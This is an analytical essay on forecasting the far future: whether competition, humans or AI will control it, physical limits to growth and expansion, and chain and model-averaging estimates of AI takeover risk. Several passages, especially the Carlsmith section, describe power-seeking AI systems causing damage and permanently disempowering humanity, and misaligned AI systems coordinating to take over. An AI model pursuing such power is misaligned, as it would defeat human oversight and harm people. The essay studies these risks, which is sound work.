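Assadi argues only that dismissing an evolutionary future requires confidence in specific claims about the future, not that such a future is likely. His main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or become farmers. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake because nobody chose it.

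Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, so the example does not show that a civilisation with better technology would also fail to choose. Many countries today restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers a competitive disadvantage, and they have survived. This might suggest that a modern civilisation would succeed, but he gives two reasons why competition may be unusually weak at present. First, people are far richer than they need to be to survive, though population growth could eventually use up the surplus if total wealth has a limit. Second, technology changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to displace the rest before conditions change again, and this may also end.

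Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could let humanity choose its future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but have bad long-run effects. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. A strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its competitors. Farmers displaced foragers elsewhere, but the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

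If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three conditions, the lower bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. For the bound to be 1%, a forecaster would have to be 99% sure that one of the conditions is false, or about 78% sure that each is false.

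The second and third probabilities are conditional. Whatever prevents a world government, such as deep distrust between states, would probably make other agreements harder too, so a forecaster who estimates the factors as if they were independent will usually get too low an answer. Beliefs about defence affect the first and last factors in opposite directions. Strong defences make world conquest harder, so a forecaster who comes to expect them might raise the first factor from 0.7 to 0.9 and cut the last from 0.5 to 0.2. The bound would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.11, whereas changing only the last factor would lower it to about 0.08.

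These figures assume that neither human extinction nor an AI takeover comes first, so Assadi multiplies them by the probability that neither does. A 5% chance of one or the other lowers the bound from 0.21 to 0.21 × 0.95, or about 0.20, and a 50% chance lowers it to 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105. Even a forecaster who is very worried about AI takeover should therefore give some weight to an evolutionary future. The correction treats AI takeover and an evolutionary future as mutually exclusive. If many AI systems took power and then competed with one another, the result might be both, and excluding it would make the estimate too low.

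### Is an evolutionary future inevitable without the three conditions?

Assadi presents this premise as a view one might take, and it is probably too strong. Competition sometimes leads to results people would have chosen anyway, and a future that many would have chosen is not evolutionary by his definition. Selection can also be weak. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. States that could not coordinate on everything might still agree on the few practices that mattered most, as they did when they restricted chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

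Groups with unusual values could also compete as hard as anyone else and wait to act on those values. In the earlier example, the spenders could reinvest everything for a thousand years and begin spending once they were safe. Assadi discusses this strategy as a way to reach a period when defence is dominant. If no such period came, the spenders would have to postpone spending forever. They would also have to avoid coming to value growth for its own sake.

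The conditions may not be enough to prevent an evolutionary future either. A world government might not use its powers, or might last a million years and then break up into competing states, with most of the Earth's habitable future still ahead. Choosing a future also requires knowledge of the long-run effects of present decisions, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone could have it. A fuller calculation includes both kinds of doubt. Let a be the probability that all three conditions are absent, q the chance of an evolutionary future in that case, and r its chance otherwise. Then

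P(evolutionary future) = a × q + (1 − a) × r

Assadi's bound sets q to 1 and allows r to be zero or more. If a is 0.21, q is 0.6 and r is 0.1, the result is 0.126 + 0.079, or about 0.21 again. But if r is zero, the result is only 0.13, so 0.21 is not a true lower bound for anyone who doubts the premise. The broader conclusion still holds, because q would have to be below 0.05 to bring the first term down to 1%, and these objections don't justify a figure that low.

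### Four assumptions that change the outcome

The arguments for the three outcomes overlap heavily, and much of the disagreement is about four assumptions. The table lists the outcome that each assumption favours if the other three are left open.

| Assumption | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can set AI goals reliably | Human control, unless competition overrides it | AI control, or competition among AI systems |
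| One actor gets far ahead | Control by that actor's leaders, or by its AI systems if they have the wrong goals | Evolutionary future, unless rivals can make agreements or defend themselves |
| Advanced AIs can make binding commitments | Joint control by the parties to the agreement, human or AI | Evolutionary future, unless one actor wins or defence is strong |
| Defence beats attack | Lasting control by whoever holds each territory | Conquest by one actor, or an evolutionary future |

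Reliable goal-setting mostly affects whether humans or AI systems have control, while the other three assumptions mostly affect whether anyone has control. A breakthrough in AI safety could therefore make a forecaster much less worried about AI takeover without changing their view of whether competition will determine the future.

**Goals.** Davidson doubts that AI systems would remain slightly misaligned for long. Systems well aligned enough to help fix the problem could improve each new generation, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work would pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover. He admits that a middle case could persist, in which AI systems neither help much nor interfere. Even perfect goal-setting would not guarantee human control, because a company under pressure could deliberately give its AI systems the goal of growing as fast as possible.

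One country or company might grow so much faster than its rivals that it gains a decisive lead. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests that a country or company with a temporary lead could claim resources elsewhere in the solar system, where about a billion times as much solar energy is available as reaches the Earth, and outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Rivals might try to stop this. A Forethought podcast about American dominance of space launches discusses jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites as possible responses. Economic size is also an imperfect measure of power. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear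 weapons and artillery give it far more influence than that suggests. And if several countries accelerated at about the same time, perhaps none would gain a decisive lead.

**Binding commitments.** Rational rivals can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting, but the stronger country might use its new land to demand more, and the weaker one knows this. They may also disagree about the odds, because each would weaken itself by revealing its military secrets. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve both problems by showing one another their code and modifying themselves so they cannot break their promises. Someone sure of this could reasonably consider an evolutionary future very unlikely.

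Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems could coordinate almost perfectly. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may find their code as hard to read or change as we find human brains. Joint engineering projects are also open to sabotage. In a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament, entrants had to write software that appeared to verify warheads honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. Advanced AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent because trustworthy partners get better deals, but technology could equally make deception easier, and it seems too early to be confident either way. Near-perfect coordination also might not help humans, since AI systems with the wrong goals could use it to take over together.

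Coordination would also be easier if the parties wanted similar things. Assadi considers whether better evidence or moral progress might bring people's values closer together, and whether greater wealth would make conflict less attractive. A rich person usually gains less from an extra dollar than a poor person does, so rich societies have less to gain from fighting over resources. But this pattern comes from human psychology, and AI systems or modified humans might not share it.

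**Defence.** The expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, and attacks across interstellar distances may be difficult long before then. If so, as MacAskill argues in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, whoever first settled each star system could keep it indefinitely. Later trades would still depend heavily on who had settled what. But if a long race for territory came first, competition might already have selected the winners and changed their values before they had anything to defend. Strong defences could also preserve a dictatorship or an AI takeover as well as a democracy.

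### Control is not the same as a good outcome

Assadi defines an evolutionary future neutrally. Competition produced much that people value today, and a future that nobody chose could also turn out well. But he thinks such a future could be an existential catastrophe, because the best possible future may be many times better than a good one and there is no reason to expect competition to produce it. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, calls this possible loss "value erosion". Writers who have studied particular evolutionary futures disagree about how pleasant life in them would be.

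Human control of the future could be terrible. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind and fill the government, army and police with copies of himself. A future dictator might not need surveillance, because the regime could design its citizens to support it. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to AI systems could be an improvement if the systems had good goals and better judgement than the people they replaced. If humans had chosen those goals, the future would still count as human-controlled.

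The belief that AI takeover would be bad in the long term also requires a judgement about values. An AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, which would have to be compared with a human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers will expect the AI civilisation to be worse. But he sees no strong reason to judge that question while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. He also argues that the futures humans might choose differ enormously in value, so little can be inferred about how good the future will be from a forecast of human control alone.

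A world government would be the most direct way to prevent an evolutionary future, but it would also increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that such a regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be a more promising aim. He also warns that the effort may be futile, because the stronger the evidence that competition overrides leaders' decisions, the less reason there is to expect a decision made now to stop it.

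## Claims about the far future that many causal models share

Some claims about the far future are meant to hold whether humans, AI systems or nobody ends up in control. They depend mainly on arithmetic and physics, so they require fewer assumptions about what governments and companies will do.

### Present growth cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky adapts a calculation from Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually slow down, speed up until it hits a limit, or collapse.

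The conclusion barely depends on the exact numbers. If the galaxy had ten times as many atoms, 2% growth could continue for only about 116 more years. The date, however, depends on the growth model. In the earlier example, where both economies start at 2.5% growth, the steady one would take about 6,400 years to grow 10^70-fold, while the accelerating one would take about 118 years.

One objection is that value need not scale with matter. People pay for songs and medical advice as well as steel, and better ideas can make the same atoms more valuable. Karnofsky replies in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a deliberately extreme example. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that level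 in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold.) After another 1,200 years at that rate, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still. He accepts that this is not a proof.

*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues more generally that, because nothing travels faster than light, the matter a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. If value is proportional to matter, the growth rate after t years of expansion is at most 3/t, which is 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. The paper also calculates that if the whole galaxy were turned into people who each produced 10^100 dollars of value a year, the return over 100,000 years would be only 0.3% a year.

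These calculations assume a limit on how much value a given amount of matter can hold. Sandberg and Manheim argue that there must be one, because matter can store only a finite amount of information. But that limit could be extremely high. They estimate that the Milky Way could store at most 10^134 bits. If value could be as large as the largest whole number that fits in that many bits, it could double 10^134 times, and 2% annual growth could continue for more than 10^135 years. They doubt that anyone would value merely storing huge numbers, which seems right. Still, the claim that growth must end within 10,000 years depends on a judgement about what minds could value, as well as on physics.

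So the argument rules out 2% growth for the next 10,000 years unless some experience is worth astronomically more than anything humans have known, or our understanding of physics is badly wrong. But it gives little idea of when growth will slow. The physicist Tom Murphy estimated that if power use kept growing by 2.3% a year, waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable in about 400 years. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) tests how much such dates depend on β, a parameter for how much harder innovation becomes as technology improves. The paper assumes that output keeps growing at its historical rate, so slower innovation means the economy needs more power.

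| β | Time until the waste-heat limit |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Less than 100 years |
| 1.1 | Less than 200 years |
| 1.045 (matches past growth) | About 300 years |
| 1 | More than 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | Never, in this model |

Published estimates of β for different industries range from 0.9 to 7.2, so the model cannot give a useful date. It also assumes that people and industry stay on Earth.

### Every view of the long run is strange

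Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* compares three views. On his own view, advanced AI could cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, after which our descendants, possibly digital ones, could settle the galaxy. On the "conservative" view, this will happen but could take 500 or even 100,000 years. On the "skeptical" view, it will never happen.

If either of the first two views is right, people today live at an extraordinary time. Even 100,000 years is less than a thousandth of 1% of the age of the universe, so we would be among the first members of a civilisation that might last for billions of years. The third view avoids this conclusion, but anyone sure of it must also be very confident of a claim such as that settling other star systems is impossible, that nobody will ever choose to do it, or that humanity will die out without leaving behind AI systems that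 could do it instead.

The three views cover every possibility, since expansion must happen soon, later or never, so the list is robust but trivial. The substantive claim is that each view is strange, which doesn't establish how probable any of them is. Karnofsky gives the reasons for the sceptical view a combined probability of more than 50%, and objects only to treating them as overwhelmingly likely. His argument is therefore compatible with thinking that we probably live at an ordinary time, but not with being nearly certain of it.

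Some critics are much more confident that distance will keep us at home. In *Cosmological thinking* (2010), the physicist Bertolami calls distance an insurmountable obstacle to exploring in person beyond our immediate cosmic neighbourhood. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) quotes the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson's line that "the solar system is our one and only home", but expresses the hope that it will prove wrong. Distance is a strong objection to sending living people, but a weaker one to sending small machines that can shut down for the journey and build what they need when they arrive.

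The apparent emptiness of the galaxy is harder to interpret. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign of any such probes. Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare. Another possibility is that something usually stops civilisations from expanding, in which case it may stop us too. Karnofsky says signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way towards the sceptical view.

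### How far a civilisation could expand

Armstrong and Sandberg also work out how a future civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Self-copying machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power the launches, which would use at most six hours of the Sun's output. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival.

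Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine of this kind, so the paper repeats the calculation for a 500-tonne machine based on a detailed design from 1980. The launches would then take up to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy, so the conclusion holds even for a machine nearly 17 million times heavier. However, both versions assume that machines can do every necessary task without human help and still work after travelling for millions of years or more, and a lighter probe will not help if either assumption is wrong.

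Even a perfect probe could reach only part of the universe, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains the limit. Let a(t) be the scale of the universe at time t, relative to its scale today. Light that leaves now can eventually reach galaxies whose present distance is

r = ∫ c dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light and the integral runs from now to the infinite future. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy makes the expansion accelerate until a(t) grows exponentially. Each further billion years then adds less to the total, which never exceeds 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe.

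A craft that maintains half the speed of light can go half as far as light can, so it can reach only an eighth as many galaxies. It needs continued thrust to maintain that speed, because the expansion of space slows down anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes, launched at half the speed of light, travel only about 4 billion light years instead of 8, which cuts the number of reachable galaxies by roughly another factor of eight.

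The limit applies to both humans and AI systems. It rules out both endless expansion and a single civilisation that stays in contact across the whole region forever. After about 150 billion years, nothing sent from our own small group of galaxies will be able to reach any other group.

All of this depends on how dark energy behaves, which cosmologists describe with w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets w at −1. Ord explains that any value between −1 and −1/3 would leave a finite number of reachable galaxies. If w were above −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

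Recent observations have made the standard value less certain. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a survey of millions of galaxies whose results don't match current theory and hint at a remote possibility that the universe will collapse. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports similar evidence from exploding stars. But Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) points out that the signal in the galaxy survey appears only when combined with other data, and that another 2026 result weakened part of the case. Dark energy could also fade somewhat without ending the acceleration of the universe's expansion. The claim that only a finite number of galaxies are within reach is therefore well supported but could still be false. The argument about growth is safer because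 it depends only on the speed of light as a limit.

### Digital minds and lasting institutions

The previous section described how AGI could help a human or AI ruler lock in its goals. Karnofsky suggests that digital people, which are computer simulations of human minds, could also make lock-in possible. Whoever ran their virtual world could program it to reset or correct itself whenever society began to change in a forbidden way, for example if the ruling religion lost its dominance.

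Storage would not be an obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in a human brain would take up about 100 terabytes. A gram of diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as zeros and ones could in theory hold such records for everyone in Britain. Researchers have already stored data in DNA at about 1% of that density. Nobody knows whether a record of the connections would be enough to recreate a mind, but the argument doesn't require human minds, since AI systems could run the institutions.

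To show that very stable institutions are possible, it is enough to describe one design that would work. To show that they are likely, a forecaster has to say how often each causal model would produce them, and how probable each model is:

P(stable) = Σ P(M) × P(stable | M)

Suppose there are three models. In the first, a single power dominates the world and uses digital minds to enforce its rules, and the chance of very stable institutions is 80%. In the second, rivals with digital minds keep competing, and the chance is 10%. In the third, nobody can build digital minds that can run an institution, and the chance is zero. A forecaster who gives the models probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gets an overall chance of 51%, while one who gives them 10%, 60% and 30% gets 14%. The two disagree about how likely very stable institutions are, but both accept that they are possible, as would anyone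 who isn't certain of the third model.

A society that resets itself whenever it changes may also stop learning, and its rivals could overtake it. Distance is also a problem, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A central government could not correct a distant settlement in time, so each settlement would have to enforce the rules itself. Ord thinks spacefaring civilisations might try to stop their values from drifting, but does not assume they would succeed.

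The end of rapid growth would not make institutions permanent. Sandberg and Manheim point out that a civilisation could still change course after its growth had slowed, unless something else made its earlier decisions irreversible. Digital minds do support MacAskill's view that the future could be stable despite a history of upheaval. They would not support it if no digital system could ever run an institution, or if copies always picked up errors that nobody could correct.

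### Whether robust claims can guide decisions

A forecaster can always make a claim more robust by making it less specific. In the table, for example, each claim about the limits to growth is more specific than the one above it and needs stronger assumptions.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Growth at a constant rate will end eventually | Nothing travels faster than light, and matter can hold only a finite amount of value |
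| Growth of 2% a year will end within about 10,000 years | No experience is worth astronomically more than the best human ones |
| Waste heat will make the Earth uninhabitable within about 400 years | Power use keeps growing at 2.3% a year, and industry stays on Earth |

The first claim is the safest and the least useful. Similarly, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) concludes that eternal life is implausible in any universe, but adds that this limit may be "of more philosophical than practical" interest.

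Robust claims can also be precise. Ord's figure of 16.5 billion light years holds for any civilisation if the standard cosmology is right. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that the distant future can be easier to model than human affairs over much shorter periods. The universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, and a civilisation that expands as fast as physics allows is simple to describe. The argument applies only to civilisations that expand that fast, so it depends on an assumption about what they want.

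In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky imagines a reader responding to his argument about growth with "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" That response is reasonable for most purposes. For example, a government could assume 2% growth until 2100 without contradicting the argument.

The limit does matter when people compare present costs with benefits in the distant future. One reason to discount a future benefit is that money invested today would grow in the meantime. At 2% a year, it would grow by a factor of about 10^86 over 10,000 years, so even an enormous benefit at the end would be worth almost nothing now. Sandberg and Manheim reply that no investment could grow that much, so this reason for discounting fails over long periods. People could still discount the benefit because it might never arrive.

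None of these claims indicates whether a human-controlled, AI-controlled or evolutionary future is most likely. The claims about expansion and digital minds do suggest that a great deal could depend on who is in control.

Ord estimates that about three galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, which is only one part in five billion of the reachable region. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of it. A year's delay would therefore be worth the loss if it raised the chance of success by more than one in five billion.

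Delay has other drawbacks, though. If the risk of extinction were one in 10,000 a year, it would matter about 500,000 times as much as the galaxies lost by waiting. Whether to wait therefore depends almost entirely on how waiting would affect such risks, and forecasters disagree about that because they use different causal models. Waiting also requires someone with the power to make everyone wait. If rivals are competing for territory, they may take all of it while one group waits a million years.

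## Risk models that multiply probabilities

Whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Forecasters often estimate this with a chain model. They divide a causal story into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Assadi's bound on the chance of an evolutionary future is a short chain of this kind. Critics accept the multiplication, which follows from a basic law of probability, but question whether the steps cover every way the outcome could happen and whether people can estimate the conditional probabilities.

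### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain model of AI takeover comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect the world, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy. He estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

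| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
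| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. His overall estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and combining low or high figures for every step gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps in the note announcing this. The first step now looks far more likely than 65%. Setting it to 100% and keeping the other figures unchanged gives an overall estimate of 7.9%.

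A chain's main advantage over a single overall estimate is that it shows where people disagree. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall risks from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and their estimates for the fifth step alone ranged from less than 1% to 95%.

The fifth step combines several assumptions about how societies respond to danger. Carlsmith expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He also describes how this response could fail, for example if AI improved too quickly or if cautious developers fell behind reckless ones. He reduces all of this to a single probability, 40%. Two forecasters could both choose 40% for quite different reasons, and varying the number would not reveal that they had different causal models.

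A newer model has branches. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes its name from the informal term for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Let p₁ be the chance of transformative AI, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that an AI that takes over has the wrong goals, and p₄ the chance that one with the right goals cannot be corrected. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

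With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first path contributes 12% and the second 5.6%, totaling 17.6%. A single chain that ended with the wrong goals would leave out the second path, which is almost a third of the risk. There is no standard way to choose between such structures, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

### Putting a distribution on each step

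Carlsmith's main calculation uses a single probability for each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) uses a distribution of probabilities for each step instead. Bates, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The questions were adapted from Carlsmith's steps and concerned a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at any date, assuming somebody builds AGI.

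Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, and multiply the answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no aliens.

About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. The mean was 9.65%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds. This is calculated by converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying all n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. A few very small probabilities can greatly lower this average.

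A simpler example shows why the results are so lopsided. Suppose each of six independent steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%. The mean for each step is 60%, so the mean of the product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But in the median case three steps are at 20%, and the product is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Each low factor cuts the product by 80%, and no other factor can make up for it because a probability cannot exceed 100%. In about 11% of cases at most one step is low, and those cases account for nearly three quarters of the mean.

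The median describes a typical case, but the arithmetic mean is the right choice for a single probability. Bates's distribution gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, which alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%. When commenters raised the choice of average, Bates only weakly defended the geometric mean and replied that the shape of the distribution mattered more. If the world is probably quite safe but might be extremely dangerous, finding out which is very valuable. That is a good reason to do research if the spread reflects something research could discover, but a spread of survey answers may only show that the respondents disagree.

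Mixing different people's answers also hides that some people are optimistic about everything. Suppose one respondent answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of the two respondents' answers at random for each question, the mean falls to 2.6%. The effect in the real survey was smaller but still large. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the mean rose from 9.65% to about 17%, and the geometric figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised the geometric figure to about 7%.

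### Varying the numbers but not the structure

Bates varied the parameters but kept the structure almost completely fixed. A search for published models had found only Carlsmith's chain and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. One commenter objected that a model in which many things must all go wrong tends to give low estimates, and that the same survey applied to a model with many separate routes to catastrophe would have given much higher ones. The commenter suggested using several structures and weighting them.

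Bates agreed that structure mattered and said that examining it would need another essay. The original essay had tested only one other structure, a chain with some steps merged, which made very low risks somewhat less common but barely changed the headline result. Bates also narrowed the essay's claims to one kind of catastrophe and doubted that a better structure would necessarily raise the estimate. A follow-up essay partly supports that doubt. Its model allowed the problem of setting AI systems' goals to be solved either before or after the dangerous systems arrived, which cut the estimated risk by about a third.

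The commenter was right that the distribution left out an important source of uncertainty, but wrong that including it must raise the risk estimate. The 1.6% figure summarizes what 42 people believed about the steps of one chain and doesn't measure whether that chain is a good one.

### Missing routes, dependence and the number of steps

Carlsmith points out that his estimate is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second step. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, made a larger adjustment. His figures for the six steps multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

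Carlsmith also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish AI systems with the wrong goals, harmful human use, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. They reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because different factors matter on different routes, and they give no overall probability. If there were four independent routes and each had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total would be

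1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ = 18.5%

Blocking one route would lower the total probability only to 14.3%. But real routes are unlikely to be independent, since a weak government might block none of them.

Dependence also matters within a chain. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If a disaster requires ten of these techniques to fail, and their failures are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. But a 1% chance that a shared flaw defeats all ten raises the risk to at least 1%, which is 100 million times higher.

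Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has several layers of protection. He argues that someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should give a higher probability of disaster than it might first seem, because of how the layers relate to one another. For example, the layers might share an unknown failure rate. If each of four layers has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 1/16, or about 6%. If they instead share a failure rate r that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance is the average of r⁴, which is 1/5, or 20%.

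In principle, Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for dependence. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably failed to heed several warnings, which is a reason to expect them to fail again. A forecaster estimating the fifth step has to imagine that world rather than today's. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is difficult and people may treat the steps as less connected than they are.

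He also discusses what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate whatever the steps are about. If a forecaster never goes above 80% for any step, the final estimate can't exceed about 51% with three steps, 26% with six, or 11% with ten.

The same habit can produce a high estimate of risk if the forecaster lists the conditions for survival instead of those for catastrophe. Suppose that survival requires six things to go right, and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The risk of catastrophe is then 74%. One of Carlsmith's reviewers argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and this reviewer gave the estimate of more than 77%. Deciding which outcome needs many conditions requires a judgment about causal structure, and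 that judgment can matter more than any single probability.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, because he had already worked through the six-step version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also warns that a short chain can hide necessary conditions. Someone who forecasts the outcome directly avoids the multiplication but may forget that several unlikely things have to happen first.

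### Allowing for a flawed argument

A chain gives the probability of catastrophe if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as P(X | A), where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The probability that people actually want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the reader's estimate.

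Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1 to 2% of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them. Errors can also come from the background theory or the model that applies it to a particular case.

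*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that this would happen. Nobody can be that confident in an argument that the collider is safe, even though it may well be perfectly safe.

Ord and colleagues add that the correction matters much less when the original estimate is fairly high, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That is true if serious flaws are rare, but models of AI takeover are much less secure than calculations in physics, so the correction could be large even for an estimate of 5%. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's chain is badly wrong, and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall estimate rises from 5% to 9.5%. If the reader instead puts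 that second risk at 1%, the overall estimate falls to 3.8%. Doubt about an argument can therefore raise or lower a moderate estimate, though it almost always raises a tiny one.

### Averaging over models

The same formula works for any number of models, as in the earlier estimate of how likely very stable institutions are. Suppose that a forecaster has 90% confidence in a model that gives a 1% risk and 10% confidence in one that gives 40%. The overall risk is

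0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 0.9% + 4% = 4.9%

About four fifths of this total comes from the model the forecaster thinks is probably wrong, and it depends heavily on how unlikely that model is.

| Weight on the 40% model | Overall risk | Share that comes from the 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 29% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 68% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 82% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 91% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 98% |

Someone who wants a better estimate should therefore spend most of their effort on the unlikely model. Correcting the favoured model's answer from 1% to 0.5% would lower the total only from 4.9% to 4.45%, while ruling out the unlikely model would lower it to 1%.

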